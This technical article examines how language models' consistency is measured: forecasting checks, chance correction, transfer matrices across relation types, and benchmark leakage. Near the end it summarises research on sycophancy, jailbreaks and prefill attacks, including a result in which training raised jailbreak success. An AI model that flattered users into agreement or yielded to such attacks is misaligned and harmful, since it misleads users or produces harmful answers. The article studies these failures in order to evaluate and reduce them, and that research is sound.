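The negation average is also flawed because it includes WiC. Jang and colleagues rule out negation for WiC in their paper, but their data repository lists a WiC negation set. The correct response on that set is to keep the same answer, so the "consistency" score rewards mistakes. Without WiC, the original model's average rises from 42.3% to 54.2%. Nine of the tuned models still beat it by at least 2 percentage points, but the one tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations goes from 0.5 points above the original model to 0.1 below. Anyone who reuses a published suite should check which test sets its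 designers considered valid.

### Ten checks for probability forecasts

Probability forecasts, unlike yes-or-no answers, can violate a constraint by a little or a lot. Small violations are normal, since a model may give slightly different forecasts when asked the same question twice. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of each violation. The table lists their ten checks, each with invented forecasts that fail it. F(P) is the forecast for event P, and F(Q given P) is the forecast for Q assuming P happens.

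| Check | Condition | Forecasts that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | P 0.5, Q 0.3 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.5 + 0.4 against 0.7 + 0.4 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | P 0.5, Q 0.4, both 0.45 |
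| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | P 0.5, Q 0.4, either 0.45 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.7 against 0.5 + 0.3 |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.5 × 0.4 against 0.3 |
| CondCond | The same with three events | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 against 0.2 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q), taking F(not Q) as 1 − F(Q) | 0.5 against 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 |

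For each check, the researchers made 200 sets of related questions from prediction-market questions and 300 from news articles. They had a language model rate how relevant the events were to each other and kept the highest-rated combinations, because combining events at random would produce questions no one would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

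### Arbitrage and frequentist violations

The arbitrage measure treats the forecasts as market prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to "not P". The second forecast implies a probability of 0.4 for P, so the forecaster is in effect quoting two prices for the same event. The trader's best response is to move both prices to about 0.45. Under the market rule that Paleka and colleagues use, a trader who moves a price from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't.

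- If P happens, the trader earns ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) = −0.106 + 0.117, or about 0.01.
- If P doesn't happen, the trader earns ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) = 0.096 − 0.086, or about 0.01.

The guaranteed profit, and therefore the violation, is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use this value as the threshold for failing a check.

The frequentist measure asks whether the discrepancy is larger than random noise would explain. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Even a coherent forecaster of this kind would be slightly off. For negation, the measure divides the discrepancy by a term that reflects the expected noise:

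violation = |F(P) + F(not P) − 1| / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not P)(1 − F(not P)) + 0.001)

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.1/√0.491, or 0.143. This is above the threshold of 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations of the noise, so the pair fails. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass.

Both measures penalise the same discrepancy more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. But the first pair's arbitrage violation is 0.057, more than five times that of the second pair, and its frequentist violation is 0.303, about twice as large. This makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

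The checks can rank differently by average violation than by failure rate. On the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini had a larger average arbitrage violation on the Or check (0.11) than on AndOr (0.09), but it failed Or less often (48% against 65%). An evaluator needs both measures because a few large violations can dominate an average, and a failure rate doesn't reflect how large the violations are.

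The checks also differ in how well they predict forecasting accuracy. Across the forecasters in the study, arbitrage violations on Cond correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A negation score can still show whether a model contradicts itself, but it is weak evidence of how good the model's forecasts are.

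### How informative a constraint is

Some constraints are much easier to satisfy by chance than others, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In their 2026 paper, Richardson and colleagues address this with a test suite called PROBCT and a measure of informativeness in bits:

informativeness = −log₂(share of answer combinations that satisfy the constraint)

They also correct each score for chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

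corrected score = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table shows how much the correction matters for a raw score of 0.90.

| Constraint | Combinations that satisfy it | Informativeness | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 7 of 8 | 0.193 bits | 0.20 |
| Implication | 3 of 4 | 0.415 bits | 0.60 |
| Negation | 2 of 4 | 1 bit | 0.80 |

PROBCT has five subsets. Three cover the constraints in the table, and two cover mutual exclusivity, where exactly one of two statements should hold (a golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, Paris is in France or Germany). The exclusivity constraints are also worth 1 bit each. The suite tests models before instruction tuning, using the probability of a particular next word, such as "dog" after "a golden retriever is a". These probabilities are often tiny because many words could follow, so the researchers rescale them according to how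 many continuations are plausible. For instance, one small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "a computer is not an", which became 0.58 after rescaling.

Uninformative constraints can distort an average, as these results show. The table gives the percentage of items on which two versions of Google's Gemma 3 did better than chance.

| Subset | 270 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
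|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Implication | 79.7% | 45.2% |
| Negation | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Exclusivity, entities | 48.7% | 54.7% |
| Exclusivity, places | 18.5% | 23.8% |

Averaged over all five subsets, the small model scores 49.3% and the large one 36.7%. On the three subsets worth a full bit, the small model scores 28.6% and the large one 32.6%. This second gap is too small to mean much, because the scores for places depend heavily on the method of rescaling. But the small model's apparent lead in the overall average comes entirely from the two constraints that are easiest to satisfy. It tended to give broad conclusions ("is a mammal") higher probabilities than specific premises ("is a dog"), which satisfies an implication whether or not the model has connected the two. The large model tended to do the reverse. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that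 larger models reason worse.

The constant-answer baselines are still needed after correcting for chance. The chance level assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely, which is rarely true of a real model. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0 still gets a perfect corrected score of 1 on implication.

### An average that hid a regression

A single consistency score can improve while one relation gets much worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to forecast, with about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The reward depended on the accuracy of the answers and on how well the model's stated confidence matched the outcomes. It did not depend on consistency, so any change in consistency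 was a side effect.

They then compared the original model with the trained one, OpenForecaster-8B, on the ten checks, using questions about events up to 2028. Lower scores are better.

| Check | Change in arbitrage violation (before → after) | Change in frequentist violation (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | +46% (0.043 → 0.063) | +37% (0.198 → 0.271) |
| CondCond | −3% (0.036 → 0.035) | +1% (0.256 → 0.258) |
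| Or | −12% (0.022 → 0.019) | +28% (0.094 → 0.120) |
| Cond | −15% (0.039 → 0.033) | −2% (0.227 → 0.222) |
| ExpEvidence | −18% (0.041 → 0.034) | −19% (0.240 → 0.195) |
| AndOr | −25% (0.033 → 0.025) | −9% (0.205 → 0.187) |
| But | −31% (0.040 → 0.027) | −14% (0.234 → 0.202) |
| Paraphrase | −33% (0.030 → 0.020) | −17% (0.157 → 0.131) |
| Consequence | −67% (0.010 → 0.003) | −39% (0.048 → 0.029) |
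| And | −75% (0.016 → 0.004) | −42% (0.063 → 0.037) |
| **Average** | **−15% (0.031 → 0.026)** | **−4% (0.172 → 0.165)** |

The paper's main text gives larger improvements, of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results support only 15% and 4%.

The average arbitrage violation fell by 15% even though negation, already the worst check, became 46% worse. The size of the overall improvement also depends on choices a reader might not notice. It would be 25% if negation were left out, and 23% if the ten percentage changes were averaged instead of comparing the two averages. The Or check improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

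The results don't show why negation got worse. Training may have lowered the model's probabilities in general. A forecaster that always answers 0% passes every check except negation, so a shift toward 0% could improve several other checks while making negation worse. Comparing the model's average forecast before and after training would be an easy way to test this.

### Combining the scores

Evaluators should report a separate score for each relation, before and after training, and correct for chance where some relations are easier to satisfy than others. Without separate scores, they can't tell which relations produced a gain. Separate scoring mainly requires more test items, because each relation needs enough to give a reliable result. BECEL's negation set for RTE has 153 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Scoring more relations also makes a false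 alarm more likely. If each of ten relations has a 5% chance of showing a regression that isn't real, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Evaluators therefore need to retest any apparent regression on fresh items.

Evaluators should report the worst score next to any average, because gains on other relations can't hide it. OpenForecaster-8B's worst arbitrage score worsened from 0.043 to 0.063 while its average improved. But the worst of several scores tends to look worse than it should by chance. If a model has a true score of 80% on each of ten relations and is tested on 200 items per relation, its lowest measured score will be about 4 points too low on average. A single faulty test set can also produce the worst score. And because the worst relation may change during training, the worst score can understate a regression. By the frequentist measure,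 OpenForecaster-8B's worst score rose only 6%, from 0.256 (CondCond) to 0.271 (negation), although its negation score got 37% worse. Evaluators should therefore name the relation with the worst score and also report the largest regression.

Neither of these shows whether a model's answers about one subject fit together. Measuring that requires a joint score, which is the share of subjects for which the model passes every check. Suppose a model passes each of five checks on 90% of subjects. Its joint score is 90% if the failures all fall on the same subjects, 59% if they are independent, and 50% if they never overlap.

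A joint score requires a suite in which every check uses the same facts. BECEL can't provide one for all its relations, because no dataset in it has both transitivity and additivity items. The forecasting checks are easier to adapt. For two events P and Q, nine questions are enough to run seven of the ten checks (Negation, AndOr, And, Or, But, Cond and ExpEvidence). Running the seven separately would take 22 questions. Sharing questions saves model calls but makes more work for the question writer, since all nine have to make sense for the same pair of events.

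Sharing questions also makes the joint score strict. All seven checks use the forecast for P, so one bad forecast can make the model fail them all, and a model may improve considerably before its joint score rises. The chance level is also lower. For "A", "not A" and "B", with A implying B, only three of the eight combinations of yes-or-no answers satisfy both constraints, so random guessing passes 37.5% of the time. The evaluator has to recalculate this figure for each combination of checks.

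## Holding out whole types of relation

To learn whether consistency training makes a model more consistent on relation types absent from training, an evaluator trains the model on some types and tests it on all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, a table with the trained relation types as rows and the tested types as columns. Diagonal cells, where the trained and tested types match, show whether the training worked, and the other cells show how far its effect spread.

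Each cell should show the gain over a control model, corrected for chance, because raw scores depend on how easy a relation is. It also helps to compare this gain with the gain from training directly on the tested relation. If training on implication raises the implication score by 40 points and training on negation raises it by 10, then training on negation produces a quarter of the gain from direct training.

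### The training runs and their cost

Five relation types call for 12 training runs.

| Trained on | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One relation type | 5 | To find which relations help or harm which others |
| All but one | 5 | To test each missing relation after varied training |
| All five | 1 | To find what training can achieve when nothing is missing |
| No constraints | 1 | To measure the effect of fine-tuning alone |

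If training on one type of relation doesn't improve coherence on the others, the training may have been too narrow. A leave-one-out run, which trains on four types and tests the fifth, gives the model a better chance to become coherent in general. If the fifth type still doesn't improve, it is more likely that the model learned only the patterns it was trained on. All the runs should use the same number of training examples, or the leave-one-out runs may do better just because they have four times as much data.

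The design takes 2n + 2 runs per seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), where n is the number of relation types. Five types therefore take 12 runs per seed, or 36 with three seeds. Training on every possible combination of types would take 32 runs per seed for five types and 1,024 for ten.

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 on a single GPU by training a small set of added weights. Twelve runs are feasible at that scale. For large reasoning models, *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* calls even seven training runs unfeasible and suggests using small models to predict how large ones generalise. An evaluator who uses small models this way should repeat at least one row of the matrix at full size, because small and large models may generalise differently.

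### When a relation is truly held out

If the trained relations logically imply a relation type left out of the training data, a model that satisfies the trained relations must also satisfy the one left out. A high score on that relation is then no evidence of transfer.

Negation and implication together imply contraposition. Suppose that A implies B:

- Implication requires P(A) ≤ P(B).
- Negation requires P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and P(not B) = 1 − P(B).
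- Therefore P(not B) ≤ P(not A), which is contraposition.

The same reasoning limits how badly an imperfect model can do. With yes-or-no answers, contraposition can fail only if the model breaks the implication, the negation of A or the negation of B. If it breaks each of these on 5% of items, it breaks contraposition on at most 15%. It will therefore score at least 85% on contraposition even without any transfer.

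If a relation is both symmetric and transitive, two things related to a third are related to each other. Suppose Ann and Ben were both born in the same year as Carl. By symmetry, Carl was born in the same year as Ben, so by transitivity, Ann was born in the same year as Ben. This inference needs both properties, so a model that learned symmetry from "is married to" and transitivity from "is older than" would have to extend both to "was born in the same year as" before it could make the inference.

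The probability rules for negation and implication both follow from additivity. An event and its negation exclude each other and cover every possibility, so their probabilities must sum to 1. If A implies B, then B happens either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which can't be less than P(A).

A model can satisfy negation, implication and contraposition but still violate additivity. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and a model gives each a probability of 0.3, "A or B" a probability of 0.5, and the three negations probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. These probabilities satisfy the first three relations, but additivity requires 0.6 for "A or B".

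Because of these overlaps, a leave-one-out design doesn't always test a new relation. Suppose the suite consists of negation, implication, contraposition, symmetry and additivity of probabilities. Symmetry and additivity can each be left out alone, because the other four relations don't imply them. But the other four do imply negation, implication or contraposition, so a run that tests one of these needs to leave out other relations as well.

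| Relation to hold out | What else to remove from training |
|---|---|
| Negation | Additivity |
| Implication | Additivity, and either negation or contraposition |
| Contraposition | Additivity, and either negation or implication |
| Symmetry | Nothing |
| Additivity | Nothing |

For yes-or-no answers, a short program can check for overlaps. It lists every combination of answers, keeps those that satisfy the trained relations, and counts how many of these also satisfy the held-out one. The questions A, not A, B and not B have 16 combinations of answers. Negation leaves four, and three of the four satisfy contraposition, which is the usual chance level of 75%. Adding implication leaves three, all of which satisfy contraposition, so the chance level rises to 100% and the test can no longer detect anything.

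An early experiment shows how easily implied items can enter a test set. In *RULEBERT*, Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 20 rules, mostly about family relationships, and tested it on ten others. Each question stated a rule and some facts, so the model had to apply the rule rather than reconcile its own beliefs. Five of the test rules used only relationships that occurred in the training rules, such as "parent" and "child". The model averaged 86.6% accuracy on these five, compared with 82.3% for separate models that were each trained on the rule they were tested on.

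But three of those five rules restate training rules. For example, the training data included "if B is A's child, B is not A's parent", and the test included its contrapositive, "if B is A's parent, B is not A's child". The other two become training rules once "parent" is treated as the reverse of "child". For instance, the model was trained on "two people with the same child are married" and tested on "a person's two parents are married". The five rules about unfamiliar relationships, such as authors and their books, are better evidence. The model averaged 89.5% on these, which is impressive for rules it had never seen, though slightly below the separate models' 91.9%.

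Saeed and colleagues also found that such gains can disappear with further training. They trained a version of the model on rules about symmetric relationships and then on detecting duplicate questions. It scored 42.2% on a symmetry test after one pass through the duplicate-question data and 0% after three. Evaluators should therefore test a model after all its training is finished.

### A checklist for held-out relations

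Before treating a relation as held out, an evaluator should ask three questions:

- Can any set of answers satisfy all the trained relations and still violate this one? If not, the trained relations imply it, and the evaluator has to remove one of them from training.
- Do the training and test items share operator words, such as "not", "or" and "if"? Negation alone doesn't imply contraposition, but both use "not", and the model may have learned only how to react to that word. Some test items should express the negation differently, for example with "it is false that" or an antonym.
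- Do they share a format, such as the same instructions and answer words? A model can learn a habit about when to answer "yes" that also affects its score on other relations. Some test items should use answer words that never occurred in training.

If a model fails on a held-out relation that is also presented in new wording and a new format, the evaluator can't tell which change caused the failure. Testing the trained relations in the same new wording and format can help separate these causes.

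### The transfer matrix for LLaMa-2 7b

Calanzone and colleagues published a small transfer matrix of this kind. They fine-tuned LLaMa-2 7b on negation, on implication and on both, using the semantic loss and BeliefBank. The implication training also included whether each antecedent was true. The table gives F1 on facts and self-consistency on three relations, averaged over four pairs of answer words.

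| Trained on | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication | Contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Facts without constraints | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The researchers also scored implication and contraposition against BeliefBank's own record of which facts are true. By that measure, implication rose from 0.45 to 0.50 after training on negation and to 0.98 after training on implication. Contraposition also rose in both cases. These scores reflect both coherence and knowledge, because a model can improve them by learning the facts.

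The implication score fell from 0.45 to 0.14 after training on negation, but the separate results for each pair of answer words give reason to doubt that the training badly damaged implication.

| Answer words | Negation | Implication | Facts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.41 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| yes / no | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.45 → 0.01 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 |
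| right / wrong | 0.05 → 0.00 | 0.67 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

The training used two pairs of answer words. The paper doesn't identify them clearly, but the results suggest they were "true/false" and "yes/no". With those words, the model became almost perfectly consistent on negation and barely changed on implication. With the other two pairs, it wasn't consistent even on negation. It also accepted no true facts, so its implication scores of zero may only mean that there were no cases to score.

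So the score fell to 0.14 mainly because the model failed to transfer negation to new answer words. With the answer words on which it learned negation, the model shows almost no transfer to implication in either direction. Even the score of 1.00 may overstate what it learned, because answering "no" to every statement containing "not" and "yes" to every other statement would earn the same score. This model never answered "no" to EntailmentBank's statements.

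Training on implication did more consistent damage. Performance on negation collapsed with all four pairs of answer words, even though F1 on facts rose to 0.98. This is the result we would expect if training had fixed only the patterns it covered. The training never included negated statements, and the model apparently learned to judge a statement by its subject and property while ignoring "not".

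#### Was the transfer mostly positive?

Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the great majority of their results show positive transfer, but some of the percentages in their text don't match their table. For training on negation, they report a 19% gain in F1 on facts, but the table shows a 19% fall, from 0.27 to 0.22. They also report a 20% gain in implication measured against BeliefBank, but the table's figures give 11%. For training on implication, they describe contraposition self-consistency as worse, but it rises in the table from 0.48 to 0.52.

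Across both kinds of score, nine cells in the table measure something other than the trained relation. Six rose and three fell, but one of the six is the F1 on facts after implication training, which included facts. Only four cells measure self-consistency on a relation absent from training, and two of those rose while two fell. Splitting those four by answer words gives 16 comparisons, and self-consistency rose in five and fell in 11. In two of the five where it rose, the model had an F1 of zero.

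Both averages that rose are for contraposition. The printed formula for that column counts a violation when the model rejects "not B" and accepts "not A", a combination that contraposition allows. A correct model gives these answers whenever A is false and B is true. For example, a horse is not a dog (A) but is a mammal (B). If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the column doesn't measure contraposition.

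Even if the column's results are reliable, prompting alone can roughly match the gains it shows. Asking the original model to reason step by step raised its implication score from 0.45 to 0.64 and its contraposition score from 0.48 to 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 for contraposition after negation training.

#### Training on both relations

Training on negation and implication together improved the scores in every column. Negation scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 with all four pairs of answer words, so this gain, unlike the gain from training on negation alone, carried over to new answer words. The same training improved a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, by similar amounts.

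Contraposition follows from negation and implication, so its rise from 0.48 to 0.82 is not evidence about an unseen relation. The training constraint covered A, not A, B and not B, and specified whether A was true. When A is true, only one of the 16 combinations of answers satisfies the constraint: yes to A and B, and no to their negations. The model was therefore trained directly on the answers that contraposition requires.

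The matrix needs a control, as the row for facts without constraints shows. Ordinary fine-tuning on facts raised implication self-consistency from 0.45 to 0.76, the same score as training on both relations. The difference appears only in the other columns, where the control model did much worse on negation, contraposition and the facts themselves.

No run in this matrix trained the model on a varied set of relations and tested it on an independent one. A stronger version would add symmetry and additivity as columns, because neither follows from negation and implication. It would also repeat each run with several seeds, because a difference like 0.48 versus 0.52 could easily be noise.

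### New forms of the trained rules

A test can appear to contain new relations when it contains only new ways of writing old ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, trained models on 1,500 logic problems whose rules all had the form "if A, then B". Each problem gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. The researchers then wrote 900 test problems of the same kind and restated their rules in three ways, leaving the facts and the correct answers unchanged:

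- Material implication turns "if it rains, the match is off" into "it does not rain, or the match is off".
- Double negation turns "if it rains" into "if it is not the case that it does not rain".
- De Morgan's laws turn "if it rains or snows" into "if it does not both fail to rain and fail to snow".

A fourth version of the test mixed the restatements by choosing one at random for each reasoning step.

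LoGIST converts a formal version of each problem into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no branches that is the same for all logically equivalent versions. A small network encodes the diagram as a list of numbers, which the language model can use while it reasons. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer when the rules were restated, without and with LoGIST. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods.

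| Training method | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% → 20.1% | 18.4% → 14.2% | 17.9% → 13.1% | 19.0% → 15.8% |
| PPO | 31.5% → 15.3% | 29.7% → 15.9% | 32.0% → 15.9% | 30.6% → 13.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% → 19.9% | 32.5% → 20.1% | 34.7% → 22.4% | 37.1% → 16.6% |

LoGIST reduced inconsistency in all 12 comparisons, and roughly halved it with PPO. But the test is closest to a paraphrase test, because each restated rule means the same as the "if" rule it replaces, and the original problems already contained "not" and "or". It shows that the gain extends to unfamiliar logical wording, but not whether the model would be more consistent on new types of relation, such as symmetry or additivity.

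The model receives the diagram during the test as well as in training, and the diagram is the same before and after the rules are restated, so some of the consistency may come from this input rather than from anything the model learned. Access to the diagram can't be the whole explanation, because putting it in the prompt as text raised inconsistency on the mixed problems from 19.0% to 21.3%. LoGIST still improved accuracy when the diagrams were imperfect. When Llama had to derive the formal version itself, it got the structure right for only 73.6% of the mixed problems, but accuracy after GRPO was 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with perfect diagrams and 62.7% without LoGIST. These results don't show how consistent the trained model would be without a diagram.

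It would help to know how often Llama changed its answers before training, which Liu and colleagues don't report. Without that, the table compares two kinds of training but doesn't show whether either made the model more consistent than it was. It would also help to know how often the same model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, because some of the changes would also occur then. The drop in inconsistency was much larger than the benefit to accuracy. With GRPO, restating the rules in mixed forms lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points without LoGIST and by 6.2 with it.

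### Held-out bias types

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used the same design more thoroughly in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They studied another kind of consistency, in which a model should give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. They trained GPT-3.5 to resist one kind of cue and tested it on eight others.

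They first recorded the model's reasoning on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Then they added a remark from the user suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to produce its original reasoning anyway. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave a control model the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without the added remarks.

For most biases, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. The table shows this increase after training divided by the increase before, so 1 means no change and 0 means the bias is gone. All test questions came from datasets not used in training.

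| Bias | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| An example in the prompt has the wrong answer | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Past bets that were wise all paid off | 0.97 | 0.73 |
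| The model must explain a wrong answer it seems to have given | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Order of two options | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 0.88 | 0.63 |

This is evidence of transfer. Bias fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control, so consistency training can't be credited with the whole 37%. Each model's results are averages over eight training runs. Much of the transfer disappeared when training used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of many, with held-out bias falling by only 20% on average.

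The training brought no gain over the control when only the order of the options changed or when questions were reworded. Across ten rewordings, the spread of answers was 1.10 bits for both the consistency-trained model and the control, slightly worse than the original model's 1.01. Chua and colleagues suggest that reordering was hard because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. Reworded questions contain none either. The model may therefore have learned to ignore misleading additions to a prompt, which is broader than resisting the trained bias but much narrower than general consistency. It may also have learned to ignore too much, since its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes.

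Later work doesn't always hold out a bias type. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their test of sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) used new questions but the same kind of suggested answer as the training, so the result belongs on the diagonal of a transfer matrix.

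*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes a matrix of scores for Gemma 3 27B. It covers sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers), frustration (distressed replies after repeated rejection) and prefill attacks (where an attacker writes the start of the model's reply). Lower scores are better, and each column has its own scale.

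| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training the model to reduce frustration nearly eliminated it but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They expect training on one problem to help with another when both need the same correction, and to make the other worse when they need opposite corrections.

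The jailbreak row is harder to explain because training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, frustration and prefill attacks but didn't improve the jailbreak score on held-out questions, which went from 0.49 to 0.51. The gains elsewhere may therefore come from a side effect, such as a general change in how the model replies. A control row with ordinary fine-tuning would help to test this, but the matrix has none. The sycophancy row also comes from a different training method, which matches the model's internal activity instead of its output, so it may differ from the other rows because of the method.

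## Holding out entities and domains

To learn whether a gain extends to new entities or domains, the evaluator needs test items whose entities or domains are new to the model. Splitting the statements at random, the usual method, fails when the statements are logically related.

### How random splits leak

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 80% of statements to the training set and the rest to the test set. The data include symmetric pairs such as "Ann is married to Ben" and "Ben is married to Ann". If one statement from a pair is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set, where the model can memorise it.

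A random split also rarely holds out all three facts of a transitive triple, such as those about the ages of Ann, Ben and Carl.

| Facts of the triple in training | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.8³ = 51.2% |
| Two | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% |
| One | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% |
| None | 0.2³ = 0.8% |

An evaluator with 1,000 triples can therefore expect only eight that are completely new. If the last fact of a triple is in the test set, there is a 64% chance that both facts it follows from are in the training set.

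Rewordings cause even more leakage from training to test data. If each statement has five wordings and the evaluator splits them at random, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of a test item's other four wordings is in the training set.

Splitting the constraints instead of the statements doesn't keep test facts out of training, because one fact can belong to many constraints. The BeliefBank training data used by Calanzone and colleagues contain 1,072 facts and 14,005 implications between pairs of facts, so the average fact appears in about 26 implications. If an evaluator held out a random 20% of these implications, nearly all the facts in them would also appear in the other 80%.

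### The leak in FB15k

Knowledge graph researchers met this problem years ago. A knowledge graph stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Honolulu, city of, United States". In link prediction, a model is given a fact with the subject or object missing and ranks all the entities in the graph as candidates. FB15k, a popular benchmark for this task, has 592,213 facts about 14,951 entities from the Freebase database. WN18 is a similar benchmark built from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings.

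In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen reported that 80.9% of FB15k's test facts and 94.0% of WN18's joined two entities that already had a direct link in the training set. These figures are close to the percentage of each dataset's facts that were in its training set, 81.6% for FB15k and 93.4% for WN18. A random split would produce this result if almost every fact had one partner fact joining the same two entities, such as "hyponym" (a kind of) in one direction and "hypernym" (the broader category) in the other.

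Toutanova and Chen showed how much this mattered with a simple model that used only direct links between the two entities. Its mean reciprocal rank on FB15k was 0.779, compared with 0.555 for DistMult, which learns a list of numbers for each entity and relation. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1.

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues went further in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) and wrote a rule that could only reverse relations. If the training set contained "cat, hypernym, feline", the rule predicted "feline, hyponym, cat". The table compares the rule's mean reciprocal rank with those of DistMult and the researchers' own neural network, ConvE, on FB15k and its repaired version, FB15k-237.

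| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| DistMult | 0.654 | 0.241 |
| ConvE | 0.657 | 0.325 |

A rule that used no knowledge of the world did as well as both neural models on FB15k. It was useless on FB15k-237, where both neural models' scores fell by at least half and one model clearly outscored the other.

According to *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 by taking the facts for the 401 most frequent relations and removing relations that duplicated or reversed others, which left 237. They also ensured that no two entities linked in the training set were directly linked in the test set. This cut the share of test facts whose entities were linked in training from 80.9% to zero. It also reversed their earlier result, so that models like DistMult now did much better than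 the model that looked up direct links.

About 81% of FB15k's test facts link two entities that are also linked, in either direction, in the training facts. Later papers often describe this leak as consisting of inverses. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), for example, gives 81% as the share of test facts that are inverses of training facts. But the reversal rule ranked the right answer first for only 65.8% of test questions, so much of the remaining leak probably came from near-duplicate relations. An evaluator who removed only the inverses would have missed the near-duplicates.

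The repair of WN18 was less successful. Dettmers and colleagues removed its inverse relations to make WN18RR, but their reversal rule still scored 0.35 on it, not far below ConvE's 0.43. They attribute this to symmetric relations such as "similar to". A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so deleting one relation from each inverse pair leaves it in place. Keeping both directions of a statement on the same side of the train-test split would have solved the problem.

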